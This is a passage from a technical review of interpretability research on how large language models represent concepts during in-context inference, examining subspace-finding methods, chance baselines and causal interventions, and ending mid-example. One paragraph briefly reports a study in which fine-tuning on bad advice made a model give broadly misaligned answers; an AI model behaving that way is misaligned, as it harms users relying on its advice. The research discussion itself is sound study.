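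The squared norm $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. $G$ is the common description, with one row per concept and $r$ columns. Each column assigns a number to every concept, and might give high numbers to food and low ones to tools. $W_\ell$ maps the hidden states at layer $\ell$ to approximations of those numbers. The constraint keeps the columns distinct and rules out the trivial solution in which everything is zero. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for numerical stability.

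The problem has an exact solution. For each layer, define

$$P_\ell = X_\ell\left(X_\ell^\top X_\ell + \lambda I\right)^{-1}X_\ell^\top$$

Multiplying $P_\ell$ by a list of numbers, one per concept, returns the part of the list that a linear map can reproduce from the hidden states of layer $\ell$. The columns of $G$ are the leading eigenvectors of the sum $S = \sum_\ell P_\ell$, which are the lists that the layers together reproduce best. An eigenvalue of $S$ can't exceed the number of layers. Xu and colleagues applied GCCA to layers 38 to 79 of Llama-3.1 70B, so a list that all 42 layers could reproduce perfectly would have an eigenvalue of 42.

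The columns of $W_\ell$ span the conceptual subspace at layer $\ell$, so each layer has its own version of the subspace, but all layers share the description $G$. In practice, the subspace changes smoothly from one layer to the next.

Xu and colleagues use a permutation test to set the number of columns. They shuffle the rows of each layer's matrix independently, so a row that stands for RAISIN at layer 40 might stand for UKULELE at layer 41. This destroys any correspondence between layers for particular concepts but preserves the spread of the states within each layer. After 500 rounds, they compare each true eigenvalue with the 95th percentile of the shuffled eigenvalues of the same rank. The number of true eigenvalues above their thresholds becomes the subspace's dimension. If the true eigenvalues were 40, 31 and 22 and the thresholds were 30, 29 and 27, the subspace would have two dimensions.

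### Results across models and tasks

For Llama-3.1 70B, the shared subspace had a median dimension of 1,180 out of a possible 8,192 over five runs. The runs differed by at most five dimensions, even though each used different demonstrations. Within the subspace, the correlation between matching columns of $X_\ell W_\ell$ at different layers was close to 1, and so was the RSA alignment.

To compare contexts, Xu and colleagues repeated the whole procedure with other sets of demonstrations. Both the RSA alignment between the resulting arrangements and the overlap between the subspaces rose as the number of demonstrations increased from 1 to 24, and rose little after that. The ICML 2026 version of the study, *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, presents this rise as part of its evidence that the model builds the structure from the prompt.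 The rise fits that explanation, but it would also occur if the structure came from the weights and the demonstrations only made it clearer which task to perform.

The five smaller models also have a shared subspace, though at different depths. In the table below, layer 0 is the input embedding, and the last column gives the subspace's dimension as a fraction of the hidden state's.

| Model | Layers in GCCA | Size of hidden state | Subspace dimension, median (range) | Share |
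|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 70B | 38–79 | 8,192 | 1,180 (1,176–1,181) | 14% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 50–63 | 5,120 | 1,221 (1,218–1,224) | 24% |
| Llama-3 8B | 16–31 | 4,096 | 1,245 (1,244–1,249) | 30% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 16–31 | 4,096 | 1,250 (1,242–1,254) | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 22–28 | 3,584 | 1,292 (1,290–1,299) | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 32–36 | 2,048 | 1,537 (1,531–1,540) | 75% |

The share of the hidden state's dimensions that a subspace takes up, $r/d$, is also the average overlap between two random subspaces of that size. This chance overlap is 14% for Llama-3.1 70B and 75% for Qwen2.5 3B. A large overlap is unavoidable in the Qwen model because each subspace has 1,537 of the 2,048 dimensions. Any two must share at least 1,026 dimensions, so their overlap is at least 67%.

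Xu and colleagues found stronger alignment across contexts in the larger models. The overlap result is more impressive because smaller models have higher overlap by chance.

The paper reports that the larger models need more directions to cover 95% of a single layer's variance but have fewer shared dimensions, and concludes that they encode the relations among concepts in a more compressed way. That may be right, but the dimensions of the shared subspaces are suspiciously similar. The hidden state's size varies fourfold across the six models, while the subspace's dimension varies by only 30%. All six dimensions are between about 64% and 83% of the number of concepts in THINGS (1,854), which suggests that the size of the concept set limits them at least as much as anything about the models does. GCCA was also fit to different numbers of layers, from five in the smallest model to 42 in the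 largest.

The shared layers begin about halfway through the network in the Llama models, but more than three-quarters of the way through in the Qwen models. In Qwen2.5 7B and 3B, they include the final layer, where the hidden state almost determines the next word. A structure shared by the last five layers of a network may have more to do with choosing a word than with working out a concept.

Xu and colleagues ran the analysis on Llama-3.1 70B for four other tasks: giving a word's antonym, a country's capital, the country of a landmark ("Achelous River ⇒ Greece") and the US state of a national park ("Hot Springs National Park ⇒ Arkansas"). In each task, a shared subspace appeared at around layers 38 to 40 and lasted into the later layers. As before, the number of directions needed to cover the variance jumped, and it differed between tasks. Each subspace still captures an arrangement of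 items rather than of task concepts. The similar depth suggests that the transition is a general feature of how this model handles demonstrations followed by a query.

### Why the layers align so well

The near-perfect alignment between layers is weaker evidence of shared structure than it seems, because GCCA fits its maps to produce that alignment. With enough dimensions and few enough concepts, maps that align the layers this closely exist even when the layers have nothing in common.

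Suppose that two layers with three-dimensional hidden states represent three concepts as follows, and that we fit the maps using only RAISIN and CREPE.

| | State at layer A | State at layer B | Output of map A | Output of map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISIN | $(1, 0, 0)$ | $(0, 2, 0)$ | 1 | 1 |
| CREPE | $(1, 1, 0)$ | $(0, 0, 4)$ | −1 | −1 |
| UKULELE | $(0, 1, 1)$ | $(2, 2, 0)$ | −2 | 1 |

Map A multiplies a state by $(1, -2, 0)$ and map B by $(0, 0.5, -0.25)$. The two layers agree exactly on RAISIN and CREPE, but only because we could adjust three weights in each map and had two numbers to match. They disagree on UKULELE, which we did not use in the fit.

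*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) proves a general version of this point. When a representation has at least as many dimensions as data points, the data points can be linearly independent. Any similarity measure that ignores invertible linear changes to a representation, as canonical correlation does, gives the same score to every representation with linearly independent data points, so it can't distinguish a meaningful one from random numbers.

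If each concept contributes one row, all six models have more dimensions than rows, since even the smallest has 2,048 dimensions and there are at most 1,854 concepts. The fit presumably included all the concepts, not only those used as queries. As in the 2025 study, a fifth of the concepts served only as demonstrations, which would leave about 1,483 as queries. GCCA can't return more columns than there are rows, and it returned up to 1,540 for Qwen2.5 3B, so the fit must have included more than those 1,483.

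The published alignment score correlates the columns of $X_\ell W_\ell$ across layers, where $X_\ell$ is the same matrix GCCA used to derive $W_\ell$. The score therefore measures how well the maps fit the concepts used to derive them. Separating demonstrations from queries keeps the answers out of the prompt, but it doesn't hold out any concepts for testing the maps. RSA alignment between layers has the same weakness, because if every layer's map reproduces $G$, the similarities between concepts are the same in every layer.

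The fitting problem also changes the meaning of the permutation test. Without the penalty $\lambda$, and with linearly independent rows, every layer could reproduce every pattern. All the eigenvalues would then equal the number of layers, with or without shuffling, and the test would find no shared dimensions. With the penalty, the shuffled and unshuffled eigenvalues can differ, because each pattern's contribution at a layer is multiplied by $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\lambda)$, where $\sigma$ is the pattern's singular value at that layer. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a pattern with a squared singular value of 1 keeps 99% of its weight, and one with a squared singular value of 0.01 keeps half.

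The test measures whether the same patterns are strong or weak across layers. This is reasonable to measure, and layers with nothing in common would fail the test. But shuffling leaves the sum of the eigenvalues unchanged, so the true eigenvalues can't all exceed the shuffled ones. The resulting dimension, 1,180, marks roughly where the two sets cross, and it depends on the penalty that Xu and colleagues added for numerical stability.

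Reducing each layer to its leading directions before fitting the maps would only partly help. With $k$ directions per layer and $n$ concepts, the mean squared canonical correlation between two unrelated layers averages $k/n$, by the same calculation that gave $r/d$. For 600 directions and 1,854 concepts, this is 0.32.

### Chance baselines and what survives them

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show how much such baselines can matter. They generated pairs of unrelated random representations and scored them with standard measures of similarity, including several that use canonical correlation. The scores rose with the ratio of dimensions to data points. Their remedy is to shuffle the data points of one representation many times, find the 95th percentile $\tau$ of the shuffled scores and rescale the observed score $s$, whose maximum is 1:

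$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\ 0\right)$$

If a model's layers had an alignment of 0.99 and shuffled layers reached 0.97, the calibrated score would be 0.67. The score would be zero if shuffled layers also reached 0.99.

Gröger and colleagues then re-examined the well-known claim that the representations of different networks converge as the networks improve. They compared language models with vision models on 1,024 pairs of images and texts, using up to eight times as many dimensions as pairs. The correlation between one global measure of similarity and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, so the convergence in overall geometry was largely an artefact. The agreement in nearest neighbours was real, since the correlation for a measure of whether each data point keeps the same neighbours stayed near 0.85.

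Layers of one model have far more in common than a language model and a vision model do, so some of the alignment that Xu and colleagues found is surely genuine. They already shuffle the layers to choose a dimension. Refitting the maps to the shuffled layers and measuring the alignment would give a baseline, and fitting the maps to four-fifths of the concepts and testing them on the rest would be better still. Another check would be to compare each concept's nearest neighbours across layers. With ten neighbours per concept out of 1,854, two unrelated arrangements would share only about 0.5% of them, however large the hidden state.

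Gröger and colleagues also warn against choosing the best-matching layers and then reporting how well they match. Xu and colleagues did a milder version of this when they used high SVD overlap to select the layers for GCCA. A baseline that accounts for this would repeat the layer selection on the shuffled data.

Several results don't depend on the fitted alignment. The SVD overlap between layers involves no maps between them, so the evidence for a transition at layers 36 to 40 is unaffected, though the worry about the residual stream still applies. The comparison across contexts is safer still. Xu and colleagues fit the maps separately for each set of demonstrations, and nothing in the procedure makes one context's arrangement more like another's. Shuffling the concepts in one context would give an average RSA alignment of exactly zero, because each pair of concepts would be equally likely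 to be matched with any pair's similarity. A chance baseline also can't explain why alignment rises with the number of demonstrations, because the baseline depends on the numbers of concepts and dimensions, which stay the same. The interventions avoid the problem as well, since Xu and colleagues measure how they change the model's answers.

GCCA makes the comparison across contexts unusually demanding. Because the columns of $G$ all have the same length, a weak distinction between concepts counts as much as a strong one, such as the one between animals and food. Kornblith and colleagues criticise measures of this kind for discarding the relative sizes of directions, which are consistent across networks and useful in practice. With 1,180 equally weighted columns and 1,854 concepts, the typical cosine similarity between two concepts in the subspace would be only about 0.02, positive or negative.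 RSA alignment would be high only if different demonstrations preserved the order of these small similarities.

The main reservation about the comparison across contexts is that each concept's query uses the same description every time, so part of what stays constant may be the wording "dried grape" rather than the concept RAISIN. Using a new description in each context would separate the two.

### What the method can miss

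Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure favours information that is linear, high in variance and consistent across layers. It can therefore miss information that lacks any one of these properties. For instance, a model could encode whether two features match using two numbers that have the same sign for a match and opposite signs otherwise. A linear map from these two numbers could not recover the distinction, because no single direction separates the two cases.

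Variance is a poor guide to a direction's importance, because a small component of the hidden state can determine an answer if a later layer multiplies it by large weights. The 95% criterion drops the directions with the least variance, and the penalty in GCCA reduces the weight of the weak directions that are left.

GCCA also gives little weight to information that only a few layers hold. If layers 45 to 50 computed an intermediate result, used it and then overwrote it, that result would be available in only six of the 42 layers. It would score far lower than a pattern that persists throughout, even if the answer depended on it.

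For in-context inference, the most important limitation is that the method captures almost nothing about the task itself. All the prompts in a run have the same demonstrations, so if the model represents "name the thing described" the same way for every query, that representation adds the same vector to every row of $X_\ell$. Subtracting the average state removes this vector. Without the subtraction, the vector contributes at most one pattern to $G$, the one that gives every concept the same number. What the model has inferred about the task could therefore lie almost entirely outside the conceptual subspace.

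### Changing the dimension

Xu and colleagues checked their choice of 1,180 dimensions by repeating the analysis of Llama-3.1 70B with 64, 128, 256, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 dimensions, using 24 demonstrations each time. The results changed little with fewer than 1,180 dimensions. Layers still aligned almost perfectly, and different sets of demonstrations still produced similar arrangements and substantially overlapping subspaces.

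At 2,048 dimensions, alignment fell markedly, both between layers and between contexts. Xu and colleagues conclude that the larger subspace includes weaker directions that depend more on the context. The drop could also partly reflect the limits of the data set. With one row per concept, GCCA can find at most 1,854 patterns, so at least 194 of the 2,048 columns could not describe any further pattern. And as the number of columns approaches the number of concepts, the constraint on $G$ forces the similarity between every pair of concepts towards zero, so RSA would be correlating mostly noise.

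The interventions did not reveal a natural boundary either. Their effects grew steadily with the number of dimensions, and restoring 2,048 dimensions recovered more of the model's performance than restoring 1,180. Xu and colleagues call 1,180 a reasonable operating point, which is fair if it isn't taken as the true size of the model's conceptual space.

The smallest subspaces provide the most convincing evidence. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of an 8,192-dimensional hidden state would overlap by only 0.8%, so substantial overlap between contexts at that size can't be due to chance. It indicates that at least the strongest shared directions stay the same when the demonstrations change.

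## Tests of whether the subspace is used

The overlap between contexts shows that Llama-3.1 70B keeps much the same directions when the demonstrations change, but does not show that any later layer uses them. Xu and colleagues test whether later layers do with four interventions: restoring the subspace in a corrupted run, removing it, removing everything else, and moving the difference between two concepts from one set of demonstrations to another. The ICML version, *Emergent Structured Representations Support In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, concludes that the subspace is "a functional mediator of inference".

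All four interventions change the hidden state at the last token, one layer at a time. They use the projection onto the subspace, $P_\ell = W_\ell W_\ell^\top$, where the columns of $W_\ell$ are now perpendicular unit vectors. As a control, Xu and colleagues repeat each intervention with a random subspace of the same dimension (1,180 for this model).

### Restoring the subspace

The first test corrupts a prompt by replacing the demonstrations' descriptions, their words (the labels) or the query with mismatched text. Corrupting the labels might turn "dried grape ⇒ raisin" into "dried grape ⇒ clock". The replacement has the same number of tokens as the original, so everything else in the prompt keeps its position. During the corrupted run, the researchers copy in the clean run's state, but only inside the subspace:

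$$h_\ell^{\text{patch}} = h_\ell^{\text{corr}} + P_\ell\left(h_\ell^{\text{clean}} - h_\ell^{\text{corr}}\right)$$

To measure how far the right word recovers, Xu and colleagues divide the causal indirect effect of the patch by the total loss that the corruption caused. With $p$ for the probability of the correct word, the normalised causal indirect effect is

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\ln p_{\text{patch}} - \ln p_{\text{corr}}}{\ln p_{\text{clean}} - \ln p_{\text{corr}}}$$

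Suppose "moon" has a probability of 0.80 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.60 after the patch. The patch multiplies the corrupted probability by 12, and a full recovery would multiply it by 16, so the recovery is $\ln 12/\ln 16$, or about 90%.

With 24 demonstrations, recovery peaked at 90.9% for corrupted descriptions and 87.8% for corrupted labels, both around layer 40. For a corrupted query, it peaked at 98.2% around layer 42. The random subspaces recovered far less.

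Because these percentages are calculated with logarithms, they are higher than the share of lost probability that the patch restored. In the example, that share was only 73% (0.55 out of 0.75). The gap grows when the corrupted probability is very low, as we would expect it to be when the corrupted query describes a different object. If the probability of "moon" had fallen from 0.80 to 0.0001, a recovery of 98.2% would bring it back to about 0.68, but a recovery of 82.2%, the figure for a corrupted query at layer 78, would bring it back only to 0.16.

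Restoring the subspace recovers most of the performance lost when demonstrations are corrupted so that they no longer define a task. This is surprising because the method for finding the subspace discards whatever all the queries in a run have in common, so it should miss most of what the model has inferred about the task.

There are two plausible explanations. By layer 40, the clean state may already encode the answer to this query, so the patch would supply MOON and the model would need the demonstrations less. Or some of the information about the task may lie in the same 1,180 directions. Xu and colleagues subtract the average state when they look for the subspace but not when they patch, so the patch would copy that information too. To distinguish between these explanations, one could average the clean and corrupted states over many queries and patch in only the difference between the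 averages, which would carry information about the task but not about any particular item.

Recovery from corrupted demonstrations declines gradually after its peak, while recovery from a corrupted query stays high until layer 78. Xu and colleagues suggest that the first declines because a late patch comes after the corrupted demonstrations have driven computations that don't depend entirely on the subspace. They attribute the drop in the last layers, which occurs in all three conditions, to a shift from abstract processing to producing the word itself.

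Patching the entire hidden state would be a useful reference for these curves. After the last layer, it would recover everything, because the prediction depends only on that state. In earlier layers, it would show how much of the relevant information had reached the last token. If patching only the subspace recovered less, the difference would come from information outside the subspace.

### How demanding is a random control?

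A random subspace is a weak baseline because it contains little of the difference $\Delta$ between the clean and corrupted states. By the same calculation as for chance overlap, a patch confined to a random subspace adds $(r/d)\Delta$ on average, plus some noise in other directions. With $r = 1{,}180$ and $d = 8{,}192$, the patch moves the corrupted state only 14% of the way to the clean one.

An experiment in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) has the same weakness, though it addresses a different question. Removing a four-dimensional "persona" subspace while fine-tuning a model on bad advice reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, whereas removing a random subspace of the same size left them at 27.5%. But the persona subspace held a much larger share of the model's activity than the random one. As Nadaf acknowledges, removing any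 other directions that the model uses heavily might have had the same effect.

The same doubt applies to the conceptual subspace. It lies within the span of the differences between the 1,854 concepts, which has at most 1,853 dimensions. When only the query is corrupted and both queries are among the concepts in the fit, $\Delta$ lies within that span too. A random 1,180-dimensional subspace of the span would capture 64% of $\Delta$'s squared length on average, compared with 14% for a random subspace of the same dimension drawn from the whole hidden state. Showing that the conceptual subspace outperforms random subspaces of the span would therefore be much better evidence that the directions shared across layers have a special role.

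Stricter controls are practical. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) copies eight-dimensional subspaces between a model and a version of it trained further with reinforcement learning. Copying a random subspace from the trained version into the original closed 10% of the accuracy gap between them. Copying the eight directions of greatest variance, chosen without regard to the behaviour in question, closed 25%. When the subspaces were copied from the original into the trained version, the effects were −3% and 22% of the gap, respectively. Another option, used in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), is to draw a random subspace perpendicular to the learned one and stretch the component it adds so that both edits are equally large.

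For Llama-3.1 70B, the obvious control of this kind is the 1,180 directions of greatest variance at each layer. If these restored as much as the conceptual subspace did, the result would still show that later layers respond to this information, but finding directions shared across layers would have added nothing to the causal claim.

### Removing the subspace

The second test asks whether the subspace is necessary. On an uncorrupted prompt, Xu and colleagues delete the part of the hidden state inside it:

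$$h_\ell \leftarrow (I - P_\ell)h_\ell$$

The largest losses came around layers 44–45 and 77–78, where the log-probability of the correct word fell by more than 1. A loss of exactly 1 divides the probability by $e$, or about 2.7, so a word with a probability of 0.80 would drop to 0.29. It could still be the model's first choice if no other word exceeded 0.29. Removing random subspaces had little effect.

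If a model lost all information about the query and guessed evenly among the 1,854 objects, the probability of the correct word would fall from 0.80 to about 0.0005, a drop of 7.3 log units. Removing the subspace causes a small fraction of that drop, even at the layers where it has the largest effect, so most of the information that identifies the object must remain outside the subspace.

The information could remain in other directions of the same hidden state, or in the states of the query's tokens, which attention heads in later layers can still read. The second is less likely at layers 77–78, where only two or three layers are left to retrieve it.

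In the corrupted-query test, by contrast, the subspace at layer 42 holds MOON while the rest of the state and the query's own tokens still belong to another object, and the patch recovers 98.2% of the lost log-probability. The model also does fairly well when the subspace is empty and everything else points to MOON. So the subspace seems to hold the dominant copy of the information, and the rest of the network a weaker copy that is enough when nothing contradicts it. Xu and colleagues likewise interpret the incomplete collapse as a sign of "partial redundancy or compensatory pathways".

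Compensation of this sort is a known problem for removal experiments. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer, another layer made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports the same effect when single attention heads are removed, though the repair was imperfect and noisy. A small loss after removing a component can therefore understate how much the intact model depended on it.

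It need not mean that the model has a backup, either. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons in steps and measured the contribution of 81 later components, mostly single neurons. For 68 of them, the contribution $E$ changed along a roughly straight line:

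$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The strength of the core signal, $\lambda$, is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal doesn't distinguish true from false, and −1 when the signal takes the value for the opposite verdict. $\gamma$ was negative in 52 of the 68 components, which Ahmad and colleagues call counterweights. As the core signal weakens, a counterweight opposes the verdict less and may eventually support it. Deleting the core would therefore make these components appear to "repair" the answer, but this happens because deletion weakens opposition already present in the intact model, not because the components switch on.

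If later layers counteract the conceptual subspace, removing it would reduce performance by less than the subspace normally contributes, even if the model has no second copy of the concept. Ahmad and colleagues studied individual neurons on a single task, so it is unknown whether later layers do this. But the possibility is a reason not to equate a small drop in performance with redundancy.

Their second point could support the opposite conclusion, because setting a component to zero is not the same as removing its information. If a neuron has the value 5 for true statements and 3 for false ones, its neutral value is 4. Setting it to zero for a true statement corresponds to $\lambda = -4$ on the scale above, which pushes the neuron well beyond its normal value for a false statement.

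The removal formula sets each state's component in the subspace to zero, which also removes the part that all the concepts share. Some of the damage may therefore come from creating an unnatural state rather than from losing the distinctions between concepts. Replacing each state's component with the average component, $h_\ell \leftarrow h_\ell - P_\ell(h_\ell - \bar{h}_\ell)$, would remove only the distinctions.

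### Keeping only the subspace

The third intervention is the reverse of removal:

$$h_\ell \leftarrow P_\ell h_\ell$$

Keeping only the subspace discards 7,012 of the 8,192 dimensions, but performance stayed close to the original across most layers and deteriorated only in the final ones. Keeping a random subspace preserved much less of the performance. The subspace therefore contains nearly everything the remaining layers need from the last token's position.

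The other positions stay intact, so later layers can still get information from the demonstrations and the query. This rereading is equally possible in the random control, where it does not restore the correct answer, so the control helps to assess how much rereading matters. But the damaged state in the control may itself disrupt rereading, so the comparison doesn't rule out an effect from it.

If information about the task lay entirely outside the subspace, this intervention would delete it from the last token. To produce this result, the model would then have to recover the information from the demonstrations or answer without it. A simpler possibility is that the subspace contains some of this information, which would also help explain the recovery from corrupted demonstrations.

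The failure in the final layers is consistent with the model converting a concept into a particular string by that point. To output a word such as "moon", the model has to settle its spelling and capitalisation and, for a longer word, the first token. These details may depend on directions that did not persist through the middle layers, and the fitting procedure would give such directions little weight.

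Xu and colleagues describe the subspace as sufficient and causally central. The isolation result is good evidence that it is sufficient, but only for one position and one layer at a time. A harder test would confine the last token to the subspace at every layer from 40 to 78, so that later layers could not restore what the first projection removed.

### Moving a difference between contexts

The fourth intervention comes closest to testing the arrangement of concepts. It takes the difference between two concepts under one set of demonstrations and applies it under another. If the concepts are arranged the same way in both contexts, the step from RAISIN to MOON in the first should, after a suitable rotation, also lead from RAISIN to MOON in the second.

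Call the source context $i$ and the target context $j$. From a training set of concepts, Xu and colleagues learn an orthogonal matrix $Q$ that aligns the source subspace with the target one. An orthogonal matrix can rotate or reflect the arrangement, but it can't stretch or bend it. They then take two concepts outside the training set, $a$ and $b$, and compute their difference within the source subspace:

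$$\delta = W_i^\top\left(h_{i,a} - h_{i,b}\right)$$

In the target context, the query describes $b$, and they shift its hidden state by the rotated difference:

$$h_{j,b} \leftarrow h_{j,b} + W_j Q\,\delta$$

In a hypothetical two-dimensional subspace, RAISIN is at $(1, 0)$ and MOON is at $(0, 1)$ in the source context, so the step from RAISIN to MOON is $(-1, 1)$. If the target arrangement is the source arrangement turned by 90 degrees, RAISIN is at $(0, 1)$ and MOON is at $(-1, 0)$. Turning the step by 90 degrees gives $(-1, -1)$, and adding it to RAISIN's new position gives $(-1, 0)$, which is MOON's new position. Without the rotation, the step would lead from RAISIN to $(-1, 2)$ instead of MOON's position.

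The causal mediation score is the change that the shift produces in $\ln p_a - \ln p_b$, where $p_a$ and $p_b$ are the probabilities of the two words. It peaked at 17.1 around layer 44 and was still 10.4 at layer 78. A score of 17.1 multiplies the odds of "moon" over "raisin" by about 27 million. The effect grew with the number of demonstrations, nearly matched that of a patch taken from the target context, and far exceeded that of a random subspace.

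This is the most convincing of the four results. The model's answer moves towards a specified word, which random damage would not cause. The concepts are also new to $Q$, so the alignment can't have memorised them. It is hard to see how later layers could respond this way without using something in the subspace that identifies the concept.

It is less clear whether later layers use the arrangement of the concepts. The experiment works if each concept's code stays the same across contexts, apart from a rotation. Later layers could simply look up a word for each code, without using the distances between RAISIN, CREPE and UKULELE. Xu and colleagues also found considerable overlap between the subspaces for different sets of demonstrations, so a concept's code may barely move between contexts, and a direct copy without $Q$ might work almost as well. Reporting the score for a direct copy would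 show how much the alignment contributes.

The shift could also carry the identity of the word instead of the concept. To check, one could take the difference between the model's states on prompts of the form "raisin ⇒ raisin" and "moon ⇒ moon", which Xu and colleagues used as a control in 2024, and transfer it into a prompt with descriptions. If this worked equally well, the later layers would need only the word. To test the geometry itself, one could move a state part of the way from one concept to another and check whether the model starts to favour objects that lie between them. Subspace patches in general can also produce the expected answer through a pathway that is normally dormant, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes.

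On the further tasks (antonyms, capitals, landmarks and national parks), all four interventions gave similar results in Llama-3.1 70B, though the layers with the largest effects varied. The findings are therefore unlikely to be specific to dictionary definitions. The experiments didn't test whether the tasks share a single subspace, which could be done directly by trying to restore answers about capitals with a subspace found from antonyms.

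### Why removal hurts less with more demonstrations

As the number of demonstrations increased, removing the subspace reduced performance less, and the subspace alone was sufficient for the model until a later layer. Xu and colleagues interpret the two trends together as "a more robust reliance on the subspace as contextual information accumulates".

The second trend is consistent with that reading, but the first is harder to reconcile with it, because we would expect removing the subspace to hurt more if the model depended on it more heavily. The smaller losses instead suggest that extra demonstrations give the model additional ways to reach the answer, so the subspace becomes more complete but less necessary.

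Both trends might also have a simpler cause. More demonstrations raised the model's accuracy, from 74.6% with one to 88.0% with 24. They probably also made the model more confident, and the same intervention can lower the probability of a confident answer by less. For a choice between two words whose scores differ by $g$ before the model turns them into probabilities, the probability of the higher-scoring word is $1/(1+e^{-g})$. The table shows how this probability changes if an intervention reduces $g$ by 2.

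| Lead before | Probability before | Lead after | Probability after | Loss of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.11 |

The intervention reduces the lead by the same amount in both rows, but the loss that Xu and colleagues would record is five times smaller in the second. A larger lead would make the answer more resistant both to removing the subspace and to removing everything else, even if the model's reliance on the subspace had not changed. Measuring the lead instead of the probability would largely remove this effect. If removing the subspace still reduced the lead by less as demonstrations were added, the case for redundancy would be much stronger.

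### Smaller models and larger shares

The six models date from 2024 and are all base models, trained only to predict text. Most models people use today are further trained to follow instructions, and Xu and colleagues do not determine how that training changes a model's dependence on its context.

The pattern was generally similar but weaker in the five smaller models. Restoring the subspace still recovered much of the lost performance, but its advantage over a random subspace was narrower than in Llama-3.1 70B, and the transfer effects were smaller. In Qwen2.5 3B, the smallest model, random subspaces often did as well as the conceptual subspace or better. Xu and colleagues conclude that larger models use a well-defined conceptual subspace, while smaller ones rely on more diffuse representations.

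The control works differently for Qwen2.5 3B, however, because a random subspace as large as the conceptual one takes up 75% of this model's hidden state, compared with 14% in Llama-3.1 70B. The next table shows how this affects random subspaces on average.

| Intervention with a random subspace | Llama-3.1 70B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Restoring: distance moved towards the clean state | 14% | 75% |
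| Removing: cosine similarity to the original state | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| Keeping only the subspace: cosine similarity to the original state | 0.38 | 0.87 |

In the larger model, a random patch restores little, a random removal damages little, and keeping only a random subspace destroys most of the state. The conceptual subspace therefore has plenty of room to do better than the random control. All three results reverse in the 3-billion-parameter model, where a random patch restores most of the state and a random removal badly damages it. A conceptual subspace could matter a great deal there and still look no better than a random one.

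A random subspace can even do better if the model uses information from dimensions that the conceptual subspace omits. The conceptual subspace omits 511 of the 2,048 dimensions entirely, whereas a random one captures about 75% of the information in every direction. Qwen2.5 3B plausibly uses those 511 dimensions here, because the analysis covers only its last five layers, where the model is preparing to output a word. Even Llama-3.1 70B depended on more than its conceptual subspace at that stage.

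So the results for Qwen2.5 3B are poor evidence that small models work differently. The share is a less complete explanation for the models in between, where it ranges from 24% in Qwen2.5 32B to 36% in Qwen2.5 7B. The contrast evidently remains at a share of about a quarter, because when Xu and colleagues enlarged the subspace in Llama-3.1 70B to 2,048 dimensions, or 25% of the total, removing a random subspace still had little effect and removing the conceptual one did significantly more damage.

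The share is also unlikely to explain the weaker transfer in smaller models. A larger share makes the random control stronger, but it should not reduce the effect of the conceptual subspace itself. The weaker transfer is the study's best evidence that scale matters, but smaller models may be less confident in their answers, which would lower their scores without any difference in mechanism.

Across these six models, the share falls as the number of parameters rises, so comparing them can't separate their effects, but matching the shares would. In Qwen2.5 3B, a subspace with the same 14% share as in Llama-3.1 70B would have 295 dimensions. If the 295 leading shared directions clearly outperformed random subspaces of that size, the small model's apparent failure would be mostly an artefact of the control. If they did not, the case for a real difference between small and large models would be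 considerably stronger, though the analysis would also have to include layers before the last five.

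## Small subspaces that carry the task

Xu and colleagues' subspace of about 1,200 dimensions shows how a model arranges objects when every prompt sets the same task. Tang and colleagues vary the task and look for the directions in the hidden state that determine which relation the model applies. They find about 70 in Llama-3-8B.

### A regression with a few hidden coordinates

Tang and colleagues start from linear regression, a common stand-in for in-context learning in theoretical work. Each demonstration is an input $x$ of $d$ numbers with a label $y = w \cdot x$. The weights $w$ define the task, and the learner has to estimate them from $M$ demonstrations. The main assumption is that tasks differ in only a few ways:

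$$w = U\beta$$

The matrix $U$ has $r$ perpendicular columns of length one and is the same for every task, but the $r$ numbers in $\beta$ change from task to task. The label depends on the input only through its concept coordinates, $z = U^\top x$, so the other coordinates, $t$, don't affect it.

A learner that doesn't know $U$ has to estimate all $d$ weights. Ridge regression does this by minimising the squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights:

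$$\hat{w} = (S + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_i x_i y_i, \qquad S = \frac{1}{M}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

Tang and colleagues prove that the resulting prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$f(x) = z^\top\hat\beta + \left(t^\top - z^\top A^{-1}S_{12}\right)\gamma$$

The first part is what ridge regression on the concept coordinates alone would predict. The second part, leakage, arises because the full regression puts some weight, $\gamma$, on the irrelevant coordinates. $S_{12}$ is the block of $S$ that links relevant and irrelevant coordinates, and $A$ is the block for the relevant ones plus $\lambda I$.

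Take two-dimensional inputs with $U = (1, 0)$ and $\beta = 2$, so that only the first coordinate matters. The demonstrations are $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, both with label 2, and the penalty is 0.1. On the concept coordinate alone, both inputs equal 1, and the estimate is $2/1.1 = 1.82$, a little below the true value because of the penalty. The full regression gives

$$\hat{w} = \begin{pmatrix}1.1 & 0.5\\ 0.5 & 0.6\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}2\\ 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1.71\\ 0.24\end{pmatrix}$$

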